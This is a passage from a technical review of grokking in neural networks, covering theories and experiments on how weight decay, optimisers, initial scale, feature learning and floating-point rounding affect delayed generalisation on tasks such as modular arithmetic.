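The second result covers times of order 1/λ. Boursier and colleagues speed up the clock by measuring time as s = λt. On this clock the first phase is over almost at once, and the rest of the path approaches the solution of

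$$\frac{dw}{ds} = -P(w)\,w, \qquad w(0) = w_0^*$$

Here P(w) keeps only the part of a movement that runs along M, so the weights shrink as directly as they can without leaving the set of good fits. In the linear model, this equation reduces to the formula for g.

The result needs two assumptions:

1. The loss is smooth, and the weights stay bounded when training runs without weight decay. There is also a technical condition that rules out pathological functions and that ordinary combinations of polynomials, exponentials and logarithms satisfy.
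2. M is a smooth surface made up entirely of local minima, and the loss curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction that leads off it.

Boursier and colleagues also showed that, for small λ, the weights finish close to a point on M where no small movement along M reduces the norm to first order. This point need not have the smallest norm on all of M. If the slow path settles at a strict local minimum of the norm, the trained weights end up near that minimum.

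The theorem requires the weights to stay bounded, which excludes most of the experiments that made grokking famous. Those experiments use cross-entropy loss, under which the weights grow without bound if there is no weight decay, so the first phase has no end point from which the drift could start. The theorem also doesn't cover momentum, random batches or AdamW. The omission of AdamW matters because it never leaves the half-and-half fit in the linear model.

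### Why a smaller norm need not mean better test accuracy

Boursier and colleagues make clear that the theorem does not cover test error. They argue that the drift explains grokking because smaller weights often go with better generalisation, a pattern observed in many models that they did not prove.

The result changes if the shared weight in the linear model is multiplied by a fifth. With 5 training examples, the least-norm fit then gets only a sixth of its output from the shared rule. A model that starts with half its output from the rule will drift to one sixth at the same rate λ, and its output on a new example will fall from 0.5 to 0.17. Both assumptions hold and both phases occur, but the model gets worse at new examples. The networks that lost the rule after Varma and colleagues removed most of their training data may have drifted in this way.

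The drift did help in experiments by Boursier and colleagues. In one, a model had to recover a 20-by-20 table of numbers from half of its entries. The true table had rank 3, meaning that every row was a mixture of the same three rows. The model multiplied two smaller matrices, whose product could represent any table up to rank 10, and was trained with weight decay λ = 0.001. Training error fell to nearly zero by about t = 1, but the model's table was still wrong and had high rank. From about t = 100, all but three of the components that make up the rank began to fade, and by t = 10,000 the model had found the true table.

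Their proof doesn't quite cover this end point. For matrix problems, they showed that M is a smooth surface only after removing the singular matrices, those with less than full rank. The smallest-norm factors of a low-rank table are singular. The theorem can therefore describe the drift towards such a table, but the table lies at the edge of the region the theorem covers. Boursier and colleagues leave open how to treat these points.

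They also trained a network of 100 ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, on ten points from a curve with three bends. The network again fitted the points with a poor curve first, then moved to a simpler one as its weights shrank. ReLU units have a kink at zero, so they don't meet the theorem's smoothness assumption. This result is therefore only evidence that the same behaviour occurs outside the theorem's conditions.

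### Proofs that include the test error

An earlier theory tied the first phase to large starting weights. With these, a network can fit its data by changing each weight only slightly, so its internal features stay almost as random as at the start. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, analysed training with large initial weights and small weight decay. Early in training, the optimiser is biased towards solutions that overfit. Later, a different bias corrects the overfitting, which can make test accuracy rise sharply. The paper notes that other late biases, such as one towards wide margins between classes, could cause the same rise without weight decay, though perhaps a less sharp one.

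Their analysis covers both classification and regression, unlike the theorem of Boursier and colleagues. But it relies on a more artificial limit, in which the initial weights grow to infinity while λ shrinks to zero at a rate tied to that growth. Boursier and colleagues also object that the analysis leaves out the slow drift itself and gives no guarantee about what happens after a certain time.

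Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, raise the different objection that the general result of Lyu and colleagues guarantees only that training reaches a point where the norm cannot fall further to first order, which isn't enough to prove that the model generalises. Xu and colleagues set out to prove all three parts of grokking in one setting: early fitting, a long period of poor test performance, and finally good test performance.

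The analysis uses ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty. The model has m adjustable weights and is trained on n examples, with m much larger than n. Some linear rule produces the right answers exactly. The starting weights are random, with variance ν², and training uses ordinary gradient descent.

The proof splits the weights into two parts. The first affects the outputs on the training examples, and training corrects it quickly. The second affects only the outputs on new examples. It starts out random, and each step only multiplies it by (1 − ηλ). Until it has decayed, it makes predictions on new inputs less accurate.

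Let $t_1$ be the last step at which the training error is still above a small threshold ε, and $t_2$ the first step at which the test error is below it. For inputs drawn from a bell curve, with ηλ no greater than 0.01, Xu and colleagues derived the bounds

$$t_1 \le \frac{n\,\ln(14m\nu^2/\varepsilon)}{2\eta\,s}, \qquad t_2 \ge \frac{1}{2.02\,\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{(m-n)\nu^2}{8m\varepsilon}$$

The number s measures how strongly the training data determine the direction they determine least, excluding directions they don't determine at all. Their standard experiment had n = 100, m = 1,000, ν² = 1, η = 1, λ = 0.0001 and ε = 0.01. With s = 0.47, a typical value at these sizes, the bounds imply that fitting ends before about step 1,500 and generalisation starts after about step 12,000.

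The formulas show how each setting changes the grokking delay:

- **Weight decay.** Making λ ten times smaller makes the bound on $t_2$ ten times larger and leaves the bound on $t_1$ alone. At λ = 0.001, the bound on $t_2$ drops to about 1,200 steps, and the bounds no longer guarantee any delay.
- **Initial weights.** Larger initial weights lengthen both phases, but only logarithmically, and they lengthen the second more. With weights that start at zero there is no leftover randomness to remove.
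- **Training examples.** In the experiments, a smaller training set lengthened the delay mainly because the model fitted it sooner.
- **Number of weights.** Adding weights made little difference once m was well above n.

Xu and colleagues conclude that grokking results from particular training conditions, and that changing those conditions can remove it without a new architecture or training method.

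The proof is complete for ridge regression, but the long delay there is the time the random starting weights take to decay. In the standard experiment, the inputs are scaled so that a model with every weight at zero has an average squared error of 1/1,000 on new examples, while the threshold for good generalisation is 1/100. A model could therefore pass the test without learning anything, as long as its starting weights decayed. The theorem guarantees learning for any chosen error ε, but the number of examples it needs grows as 1/ε², which is far more than 100 at this threshold.

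In modular addition, the network builds a rule during the slow phase that it didn't have at the start. Xu and colleagues found the same dependence on the settings in a two-layer ReLU network, but they trained it to output zero for every input, so it had no rule to build either. They also found that their method fails when no choice of weights reproduces the true answers exactly. In that case, a very small λ may prevent generalisation altogether.

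### When the smallest-norm fit generalises

If weight decay leads to the smallest-norm fit, the result depends on that fit's properties. Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, studied such fits in linear regression, measuring size by the L2 norm, the L1 norm (the sum of the coefficients' absolute values) and norms in between.

They asked how much the test error changes as a penalised model goes from an almost perfect fit to a perfect one. They compared finished solutions at different penalty strengths, so the comparison leaves out any randomness remaining from the start of training.

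| Penalty on the coefficients | Training data without noise | Training data with noise |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | No gain | Test error gets worse |
| Between L1 and L2, with a sparse rule and many more coefficients than examples | Test error improves | Test error improves |
| L1, with a sparse rule and a critical number of examples | Test error improves without limit, relative to training error | Test error gets worse |

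A sparse rule uses only a few of the available coefficients. The gain was larger for sparser rules and for norms closer to L1. When the rule was not sparse, the last step to a perfect fit increased the test error for every norm from L1 up to, but not including, L2.

In their most extreme result, they built a family of norms that mix L1 with a norm based on the largest coefficient. The smallest-norm fit matches the training data perfectly on both sides of a threshold, but it recovers the true rule exactly on one side and does no better than predicting zero for everything on the other. So a small norm by itself guarantees very little about generalisation, because the choice of norm also has to suit the rule.

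The L2 row seems to contradict the grokking that Xu and colleagues proved for an L2 penalty. Kur and colleagues explain that the delay in ridge regression comes from starting weights unrelated to the training data. Removing these weights helps, but the L2 penalty then gives no further advantage to the true rule.

In a network with several layers, penalising the squares of the weights is not the same as penalising the squares of the coefficients that the weights produce. Suppose that each coefficient c is the product of two weights, u and v. The smallest possible value of u² + v² is then 2|c|, so L2 weight decay acts as an L1 penalty on the coefficients. A rule with one coefficient of 1 and a rule with a hundred coefficients of 0.1 both have a sum of squared coefficients of 1, so a plain L2 penalty on the coefficients is the same for both. With two weights per coefficient, the smallest possible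 squared weight norm is 2 for the first rule and 20 for the second.

Boursier and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the table with missing entries, where L2 decay on the two factors favours low-rank tables. This reasoning may also apply to modular addition. The main network of Nanda and colleagues used five of 56 possible frequencies, so its rule is sparse in frequencies but not in individual weights. Their L1 penalty acted on the weights, which may be why it didn't help.

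No one has proved this for a transformer. But Kur and colleagues trained transformers on modular arithmetic and found larger late gains when they scaled down the network's outputs, which they expect to strengthen the preference for sparse rules. They did not vary the task's sparsity, and they leave open which description of the task is relevant.

### Measured delays as weight decay changes

The two-phase account predicts that halving λ will double the delay if everything else stays the same. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, varied λ for two kinds of network on addition modulo 97, using 20% of the addition table for training and a budget of 400,000 steps. They trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain stack of layers, by gradient descent with momentum at a learning rate of 0.03, and a one-layer transformer with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001. They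 did three runs at each value of λ. The last column gives the delay multiplied by λ, which should be constant if the prediction holds.

| Network | λ | Runs that grokked | Mean delay in steps | λ × delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| MLP | 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 19 |
| MLP | 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22 |
| MLP | 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 23 |
| MLP | 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 25 |
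| MLP | 0.002 and 0.005 | 0 of 3 | Did not fit the training data | – |
| Transformer | 0.01 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| Transformer | 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 202,667 | 20,000 |
| Transformer | 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 35,333 | 18,000 |
| Transformer | 1 | 3 of 3 | 44,000 | 44,000 |
| Transformer | 2 | 3 of 3 | 65,333 | 131,000 |
| Transformer | 5 | 3 of 3 | 24,000 | 120,000 |

The MLP follows the prediction closely over a tenfold range. The same rule explains the failures at the weakest setting, λ = 0.00001, where a delay of 22/λ would be 2.2 million steps, more than five times the budget. Manir and Rupa describe a narrow range of λ in which grokking occurs, but the lower edge of that range probably depends on when they stopped training.

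The transformer fits the prediction only for λ between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that, stronger decay does not consistently speed up grokking. The results are also noisy. With five runs instead of three, the mean delay was 50,800 steps at both λ = 1 and λ = 5.

Weight decay and learning rate also don't determine the delay on their own. At the same λ and learning rate, MLPs took 4.3 times as long to grok with ReLU units as with GELU units, which are smoother. The loss evidently affects how fast a network moves along the set of good fits, or how far it has to go. A difference in distance is consistent with the two-phase theorem, because different networks can have differently shaped sets of solutions.

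### Momentum and the learning rate

For gradient descent with momentum, the learning rate and λ are not quite enough to set the clock. Momentum carries a fraction β of each step over into the next. Kim solved this case exactly for linear models and found that the delay is proportional to

$$\frac{1-\beta}{\eta\lambda}$$

when the L2 penalty is part of the loss. With β = 0.9, momentum makes the drift ten times as fast, because it builds up the small, steady pull of the penalty over many steps. If the training method shrinks the weights separately, as AdamW does, momentum has no such effect on the drift and the delay is proportional to 1/(ηλ). Two experiments with the same λ, η and β can therefore differ tenfold in their delay because of how the software applies weight decay.

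Kim also distinguished two kinds of direction in which the weights can move without changing the training outputs. Movement in the first kind changes the outputs on new examples, while movement in the second changes no outputs at all. Weight decay shrinks the weights at the same rate in both, but only the first can affect generalisation. A large drop in the total weight norm may therefore come mostly from shrinkage that doesn't affect the network's outputs.

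After a linear model had fitted its data, Kim multiplied the part of its weights that affects only new examples by different factors. This left the training outputs unchanged and shifted the end of the drift by exactly the predicted amount. A tenfold increase added about 1,100 steps. The delay grows with the logarithm of the factor because exponential decay takes the same time to remove each factor of ten.

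Kim then tested the formula on the network learning addition modulo 17, with 27 combinations of η, λ and β. Among the runs that reached 90% test accuracy in the time allowed, the number of steps was almost exactly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), with an exponent of 1.01. All these runs used the same starting weights and training set, so they are good evidence about the training settings but not about how much other networks would vary.

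The formula seems to predict the length of the delay better than it describes what happens during it. The part of the weights that should have controlled the delay shrank several times more slowly than the test loss did. Kim had identified that part at step 2,000 and assumed it stayed the same, but the network's features kept changing as it learned.

### Predicting the delay under AdamW

AdamW needs separate treatment because its corrections don't fade in step with the slope of the loss. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, tried to predict the delay from the squared weight norm V. They assume that V shrinks exponentially after the network has fitted its data and that test accuracy rises when V first falls below a threshold $V_\star$. This gives

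$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{1}{2\kappa\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_\star}$$

where $V_{\text{mem}}$ is the squared norm at the moment the network has fitted its training data. The constant κ would be 1 if weight decay alone controlled the shrinkage. In one-layer transformers it was about 0.24, so the norm fell roughly four times more slowly than that.

Truong and colleagues measured κ and $V_\star$ in one setting, addition modulo 97. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the norm was about 109 after fitting and the threshold corresponded to a norm of about 50, so the formula gives a delay of around 3,100 steps. They then used the same two constants to predict the delay in 26 other runs with different learning rates and decay strengths. These delays varied by a factor of 41, and the predictions were off by 17.7% on average. Delays varied by about 20% between runs that differed only in their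 random seed, so the predictions could not have been much more accurate.

The measured delay was proportional to λ^(−1.26 ± 0.21) and to η^(−1.02 ± 0.08). Both exponents are consistent with the two-phase account, though the first is imprecise. The predicted dependence on the logarithm of the norm ratio has much weaker support. The researchers found almost no relation between the delay and the ratio of the norm after fitting to the final norm.

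The constants also don't carry over well to other setups. κ was 0.37 in one version of a two-layer transformer and 0.175 in another, and no one has derived it from AdamW's settings. For addition modulo 53, the average error rose to 67%.

In these runs too, the weights change direction as well as shrink. Shrinking all the weights in proportion hardly changes the network's answers, because its logits shrink together. Truong and colleagues found that the weight vector also had to turn by about 47° from its direction at the end of fitting before test accuracy rose. Similarly, the linear model's weights turn by about 56° before the shared weight reaches 0.95, as the private weights fall and the shared one rises.

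### Too much weight decay

The theorem of Boursier and colleagues applies as λ approaches zero, so it can't predict when weight decay becomes too strong. In Manir and Rupa's sweep, the best setting for the four-layer MLP was λ = 0.001. At twice that strength, no run reached 99% training accuracy within the 60,000-step limit.

The linear model shows no such abrupt drop. As λ increases, its training outputs fall gradually below 1, and they reach one half only at λ = 101. Depth probably explains the difference. In a chain of five layers, halving every weight halves the weight-decay gradient on each weight but divides the loss gradient by about sixteen, because the loss gradient depends on the product of the other four weights. Once the weights are small enough, the loss gradient can no longer offset weight decay, and the weights collapse towards zero.

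The point at which this happens varies a lot. In the same study, a two-layer MLP grokked at λ = 0.002 with a lower learning rate, and the transformer still grokked in all three runs at λ = 5. That strength prevented grokking in every run of the sweep in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*.

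## The view that weight decay helps grokking but does not cause it

In both the efficiency and drift accounts, weight decay pulls a network away from its memorised answers. But the run that made grokking famous had no weight decay, so networks may switch from memorising to generalising for some other reason, with weight decay only making the switch faster or more reliable. Researchers have proposed several reasons, including slow learning of useful features and rounding errors in the loss.

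### Grokking with no weight decay

In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) repeated the modular division experiment with a similar two-layer transformer. They used Adam with a learning rate of 0.001, batches of 512 equations and no weight decay. The network fitted its training data by about step 300, but its test accuracy started to rise only after step 100,000.

Simpler networks can also grok without weight decay, and they don't need Adam. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units on addition modulo 23. They trained it on 90% of the addition table, using plain gradient descent, squared error and a learning rate of 100. The network grokked while its weight norm rose. They note that this agrees with earlier results by Andrey Gromov.

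Runs that generalise without weight decay depend heavily on the training settings. On S5, Power and colleagues got some generalisation without weight decay or added noise, but only when they trained on a large share of the operation table. The learning rate had to stay within about a factor of ten, and the noise from small batches helped. In his online discussion with Kaarel, Dmitry reports that Adam and high learning rates both favoured generalising over memorising, and that lowering the learning rate and training for longer to compensate did not work as well.

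Grokking is also much rarer without weight decay:

- *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports five runs on addition modulo 31 at each decay strength, trained with Adam. None generalised without weight decay in 15,000 epochs (passes through the training data), while every run with a decay strength up to 0.003 grokked.
- In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), 20% of very small networks grokked addition modulo 10 without weight decay, compared with 90% at λ = 0.1 and none at λ = 1.
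- *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) describes networks that learned addition and multiplication together. They took about 13,000 steps to grok at λ = 1 and 98,000 at λ = 0.1, and never grokked at λ = 0.

In the last of these studies, λ multiplied by the number of steps stays between about 8,100 and 9,800 for every λ from 0.1 to 0.5. The drift account predicts this, so weight decay probably determined the speed of grokking in that study. But some of the runs without weight decay may have stopped too early, since Thilak and colleagues' network needed more than 100,000 steps.

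In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026), removing weight decay from a network that had already grokked a bracket-matching task lowered its accuracy by only 0.009, which suggests that the network barely needed weight decay to keep the rule. The paper concludes that weight decay drives the later compression of the weights, not generalisation. But this test started after the network had learned the rule, so it can't show why the network learned it. The efficiency account also predicts that the rule should survive without weight decay, since nothing pushes the network back towards memorising.

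The rule may not hold over much longer training. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, the networks that eventually stopped generalising were trained without weight decay, and their weight norm rose throughout. In an otherwise identical experiment with weight decay of λ = 0.01, the norm fell or levelled off and test accuracy stayed at its peak.

### When the dispute is about the word

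Part of the disagreement comes from "grokking" having two meanings. At the start of their discussion, Kaarel guesses that efficiency under regularisation is the main cause of most generalisation that comes long after fitting, while Dmitry calls it a "persistent myth" that grokking on modular addition needs explicit regularisation. Dmitry reports that well-designed networks often learned the rule without it, and that some designs with frozen layers did better with no regularisation.

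The two then notice that Dmitry uses "grokking" for any sudden rise in test accuracy, while Kaarel reserves it for a rise long after the network has fitted its training data. Most of Dmitry's unregularised networks generalised before they had finished memorising, which counts as immediate generalisation under Power and colleagues' definition. These results show that networks can learn the rule without weight decay, but not that they can do so long after fitting the training data. Dmitry cites Thilak and colleagues and Gromov as evidence for late generalisation.

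Dmitry also suggests how the efficiency account could cover unregularised networks. If the weights start small, training tends to reach solutions with small weights first, because they are closer. Small starting weights would then have the same effect as weight decay. This fits networks that generalise early, but it is harder to see how small starting weights would let a network memorise the training data first and then find the rule 100,000 steps later.

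### Useful features that come late

Kumar and colleagues explain the delay by how a network's features change. Features are the quantities that the hidden layers compute from the input. On this account, grokking happens as follows:

1. Early in training, the features barely change, as in the theory of Lyu and colleagues for large starting weights. The network behaves like a linear model built on these fixed features.
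2. The network finds a mixture of the fixed features that fits the training data fairly well. If the features suit the task badly, this fit fails on new examples.
3. Some training error remains and keeps changing the weights. The features gradually adapt to the task, and test performance improves.

The researchers call the first regime lazy and the second rich. In the lazy regime, with $w_0$ as the starting weights, the output on an input x is approximately

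$$f(w, x) \approx f(w_0, x) + \nabla_w f(w_0, x) \cdot (w - w_0)$$

The gradient on the right serves as the fixed features. Kumar and colleagues multiply the network's output by a number α to control how long the lazy regime lasts. With a large α, a tiny change in the weights is enough to fit the data, so the features hardly change.

A model with one weight shows why. Its output is α(w² − 1), w starts at 1, and the target output is 1. When α = 1, the weight has to grow to 1.41, and the sensitivity of the output to w, 2αw, rises by 41%. When α = 100, the weight only has to reach 1.005 and the sensitivity rises by 0.5%, so the model stays almost linear in w while fitting the target.

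Kumar and colleagues tested the idea on a task where the right answer was the square of one hidden combination of D inputs. A network that keeps its starting features needs a number of examples that grows as D², while one that adapts its features needs a number closer to D. Between these two amounts, a network can fit the training data early but generalise only after its features change. In one set of runs, networks failed to generalise with 50 examples, grokked with 120 and generalised without a delay with 500. Raising α lengthened the delay, and lowering it enough removed the delay. Mixing a small part of the correct solution into the starting weights also removed the early rise in test loss.

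These runs used neither weight decay nor Adam, so they are good evidence that grokking doesn't require either. Kumar and colleagues conclude that weight decay is neither necessary nor sufficient for grokking, but they think it helps, because shrinking all the weights disturbs the balance that keeps the features fixed. They cite a proof that weight decay changes a network's features at a rate proportional to λ. Their account therefore predicts a delay proportional to 1/λ, as the drift account does, so we can't tell which account is right by measuring delays.

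They also changed both settings on a transformer like that of Nanda and colleagues:

| α | λ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Long delay |
| 0.5 | 5 | No visible delay |
| 1.4 | 5 | Long delay |

So a change in output scale can cancel out a fivefold change in weight decay.

Someone who favours the efficiency account could reply that gradient descent is itself biased towards the rule. The circuit that computes the rule may grow slowly from the start, with or without weight decay, and "late features" would be another name for that growth. A rising weight norm doesn't refute this by itself, because nothing in these runs keeps the weights small. But the squared-error runs are harder to explain this way. Squared error fixes the size of the correct outputs, so a network can't keep lowering its loss by scaling them up. Kumar and colleagues found that the generalising solution still had a larger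 norm than the earlier memorising one, so if the network came to use the rule in those runs, it wasn't because the rule needed smaller weights.

The drift account explains less about these runs, because its slow phase never starts when λ = 0. Its supporters can only treat the runs as cases where the first phase, fitting the data, is itself slow.

The feature-learning account is also incomplete. Kumar and colleagues found that the transformer trained with AdamW left the lazy regime early in training and still grokked later. They therefore describe the switch from lazy to rich learning as a sufficient but not necessary mechanism. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, tried many values of α without regularisation. No value produced grokking in networks with more than one hidden layer or in networks trained with cross-entropy. Changing α could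 only move the jump in networks that already generalised at α = 1.

### Rounding errors that stop learning

Prieto and colleagues blame those failures on computer arithmetic. The cross-entropy loss involves adding 1 to a sum that shrinks exponentially as the correct answer's logit rises above the others. Single-precision numbers carry about seven significant digits, so once the sum drops below roughly 0.00000006, the computer rounds the total to exactly 1. In the earlier example with 97 possible answers, this happens when the correct answer's logit exceeds each of the others by about 21.

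At that point the computed loss is exactly zero, and so is the gradient for the correct answer's logit. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse and argue that it can stop a network from learning before it has found the rule.

The logits get this large because the network keeps lowering its loss by scaling up its weights. Prieto and colleagues found that after the network had fitted the training data, its updates pointed largely in the direction that scales up the weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers (1 would mean exactly the same direction). This scaling uses up training steps without improving the answers, which would explain the delay, and it ends in collapse if it continues for long enough.

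Weight decay opposes this scaling, and once the two balance, the remaining updates change the model's answers. On this account, weight decay fixes a problem with the loss function, and other fixes should work too.

Prieto and colleagues tried several on modular arithmetic without weight decay:

- **Higher precision.** With enough data, networks began to generalise and then stopped when collapse set in. Computing the softmax in double precision, which carries about sixteen digits, postponed the collapse and raised the final test accuracy. With only 40% of the table, the networks made no progress even in double precision.
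- **A different softmax.** The researchers replaced the exponential with a function that grows only linearly, which they call StableMax. Networks then grokked with 40% of the table, while their weight norm rose substantially.
- **No scaling.** An optimiser called ⊥Grad removes the part of each update that points along the current weights. Test accuracy reached 100% within 400 steps, without the long period of memorising first.

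They also ran the test in reverse. When they blocked the corrections for the correct answers at step 6,000 in a network that was generalising, it stopped improving.

Of the two main remedies, StableMax lets the network generalise, but only after a delay, while ⊥Grad removes the delay, so the network generalises without grokking. This suggests that rounding stops unregularised networks from learning the rule, and that the constant scaling of the logits delays learning when rounding does not stop it.

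The StableMax result is weaker evidence about rounding than it seems, because StableMax changes the loss. Its loss falls much more slowly as the logits grow, so the network has more training error left to learn from. A cleaner test would compute the original loss more accurately. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, did this by rearranging the formula so that the computer never adds the tiny sum to 1 before taking the correction.

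Without weight decay, their fix helped but did not produce full generalisation. On the task a² + b² modulo 97, a network with the standard loss climbed to 61% test accuracy, hit the rounding limit around step 1,250 and fell to 23%. With the fix, accuracy rose smoothly to 85%. When Barron and colleagues combined the fix with a weight decay of 0.2, networks reached 100% on the same task. Those runs also used a different Adam setting, so the comparison isn't exact, but weight decay seems to do something besides prevent rounding errors.

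Their runs with weight decay suggest the same. On addition modulo 31 with λ = 1, networks with the standard loss still hit the rounding limit repeatedly. This happened because, under AdamW, the correct answer's lead levels off at a point that depends on ε, a small constant that prevents division by zero. With the usual ε, that point lies just above the single-precision limit. These networks still reached 94% test accuracy on average, compared with 100% for the corrected loss. Weight decay therefore helped them generalise without keeping their logits in the safe range.

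Barron and colleagues also note that both Nanda and colleagues and Varma and colleagues used double precision to avoid these problems. So single-precision rounding is unlikely to be why Nanda and colleagues saw no sign of the rule in a typical run without weight decay.

The efficiency account can accommodate the StableMax runs because efficiency is a ratio of logits to weight norm, so it can improve while the norm rises. In theory, gradient descent with exact arithmetic improves efficiency in many kinds of network by continuing to widen the gap between right and wrong answers relative to the weight norm. Prieto and colleagues accept this theory and argue that collapse cuts the process short. On this reading, their work explains what stops an unregularised network from reaching the more efficient solution, and doesn't contradict the claim that the rule is more efficient.

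The results with ⊥Grad are harder to explain with the efficiency account. That account depends on the generalising circuit being slow to learn, but the network learned it in only a few hundred steps when ⊥Grad stopped it from scaling up its existing answers. This suggests the circuit isn't inherently slow to learn. However, ⊥Grad also keeps the weight norm nearly constant, so these results don't rule out a role for weight size.

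### Loss spikes that start learning again

The million-step run by Power and colleagues generalised without weight decay, which needs explaining if rounding errors stop learning. The likely explanation is that rounding errors can also restart learning.

In their runs without weight decay, Thilak and colleagues saw training go through cycles. In each cycle, the weights of the last layer grew rapidly, the training loss spiked, and the weights then levelled off. They called this a slingshot. Test accuracy rose almost only around these spikes. When they raised Adam's constant ε to 0.00001, the spikes disappeared, and the network failed to generalise within 500,000 steps. They saw no slingshots with stochastic gradient descent.

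Thilak and colleagues suspected that the spikes came from sharp curvature in the loss. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, traced them to rounding instead:

1. When the correct answers are far enough ahead, rounding wipes out the corrections to their logits. Tiny corrections to the wrong answers' logits survive.
2. These corrections no longer balance, so the weights drift and the last layer's inputs grow rapidly.
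3. Adam divides each correction by an estimate of its recent size. After a long spell of tiny corrections, that estimate is close to zero.
4. The drift eventually brings some training examples back below the rounding limit, and their corrections return. Adam divides them by the tiny estimate, which makes the update about forty times larger than usual. The training loss jumps.

Computing only the loss in double precision removed the spikes, which is strong evidence for this explanation. On modular division, each spike came with a step up in test accuracy, which reached 100% after 500,000 steps. Liu and colleagues also cite an estimate by Lyu and colleagues that plain gradient descent on cross-entropy would need about 10^100 steps to grok without weight decay. The late jump in the most famous example of grokking may therefore be due in large part to a numerical error.

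Barron and colleagues found that whether slingshots help depends on what else controls the weights. In networks with a normalising layer before the output and no weight decay, each spike makes the weights larger, so later steps are proportionally smaller, as if the learning rate had been reduced. In networks with weight decay, spikes only slowed grokking. In networks with neither, a single spike could ruin the solution, as in the fall from 61% to 23%.

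Liu and colleagues found that slingshots are more common at low learning rates. This counts against the view Dmitry favours in his discussion with Kaarel, that slingshots are why high learning rates help networks generalise, so something else must explain Dmitry's results.

The efficiency and drift accounts can treat slingshots as a source of noise. A large slingshot pushes the network out of its memorising solution, and the network may then settle in one that needs smaller weights. Slingshots would then act as a crude substitute for weight decay. This explanation doesn't show why the same kind of slingshot sometimes destroys a partly learned rule, and nobody has shown that the network becomes more efficient with each one.

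### A model in which weight decay gets in the way

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* analyses a model where weight decay lengthens the grokking delay. Each of n training examples has a label y of 1 or −1. One input, the core feature, equals εy, where ε is a small number (unrelated to Adam's constant), so it is a weak but perfectly reliable signal of the label. The other d inputs are random noise, which the model can use only to memorise.

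The output is

$$f(x) = uv\,x_1 + w \cdot z$$

where $x_1$ is the core feature and z is the list of noise inputs. Training adjusts u, v and the weights w by gradient flow on the squared error. The strength of the learned rule is θ = εuv, which should reach 1. Test accuracy depends only on the ratio of θ to the norm of w.

The noise weights adjust quickly. If d is close to n, they soon fit nearly all the training labels. The rule grows slowly because its input is weak and because each of its two factors grows in proportion to the other. Once the noise weights have settled, θ approximately follows

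$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = 2\varepsilon\rho\,\theta\left(1 - \theta - \frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon\rho}\right), \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{d}{n}$$

Without weight decay (λ = 0), θ grows to 1 and the model groks. As θ grows, the noise weights shrink because they have less left to fit. With weight decay, θ stops at 1 − λ/(ερ), or at zero if that is negative.

For n = 400, d = 360 and ε = 0.01, with θ starting at 0.01, the paper's formulas give these results:

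| λ | Final θ | Final test accuracy | Time to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% | 3,100 |
| 0.0001 | 0.90 | 99.9% | 3,900 |
| 0.00015 | 0.85 | 97% | 4,800 |
| 0.0002 | 0.80 | 91% | Never |
| 0.001 | 0 | 50% | Never |

At λ = 0.0002, the model passes 90% late in training but never reaches 95%, so whether it "groks" depends on the chosen target. With more noise inputs, a smaller amount of weight decay is enough to do harm. In experiments with 395 noise inputs and a very weak core feature, λ = 0.00001 kept the model below its 95% target.

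Weight decay hurts here because the rule relies on a weak input, which needs large values of u and v to produce a large output. The penalty for a given θ is therefore proportional to λ/ε. This is consistent with one part of the efficiency account, that weight decay favours whichever solution needs smaller weights. But under that account, grokking also requires the generalising circuit to be the more efficient one. This model can learn the rule even when the rule needs large weights, because the noise inputs can't fit the training labels exactly and only the rule can remove the remaining error.

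The model's main limitation is that it groks only when there are fewer noise inputs than training examples. With more noise inputs than examples, the noise weights can fit every training label, so no error remains from which to learn the rule, and test accuracy stays at chance. The model proves that delayed generalisation is possible without weight decay, but the networks in the famous experiments had ample capacity to memorise, which puts them closer to the case where the model fails to grok.

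## The view that implied facts make memorising too expensive

The other half of Branwen's summary concerns the training data. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on invented facts. They found that networks learned to combine facts sooner when the training data contained more facts that followed from others. Their explanation extends the efficiency account. A network that memorises must store every implied fact separately, while one that has learnt the rule can work out those facts from others it already stores.

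### A world of invented facts

The training data describe 2,000 entities and 200 kinds of relation. Each entity has 20 of these relations, each linking it to another entity chosen at random. That makes 40,000 atomic facts, which a network can learn only by memorising them.

Two atomic facts that share an entity can imply a third. If Barack's wife is Michelle, and Michelle was born in 1964, then Barack's wife was born in 1964. This conclusion is an inferred fact with two steps, or hops, and Michelle is the bridge entity between them. The network receives only the symbols for "Barack", "wife" and "born in", and must output "1964" without first writing "Michelle". Every name in the actual data is an arbitrary symbol, so general knowledge doesn't help.

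The researchers picked 5% of the atomic facts at random and kept them out of all two-hop training examples. The network still trained on these 2,000 isolated facts individually, along with the other 38,000 atomic facts and a random selection of the two-hop facts that follow from those 38,000.

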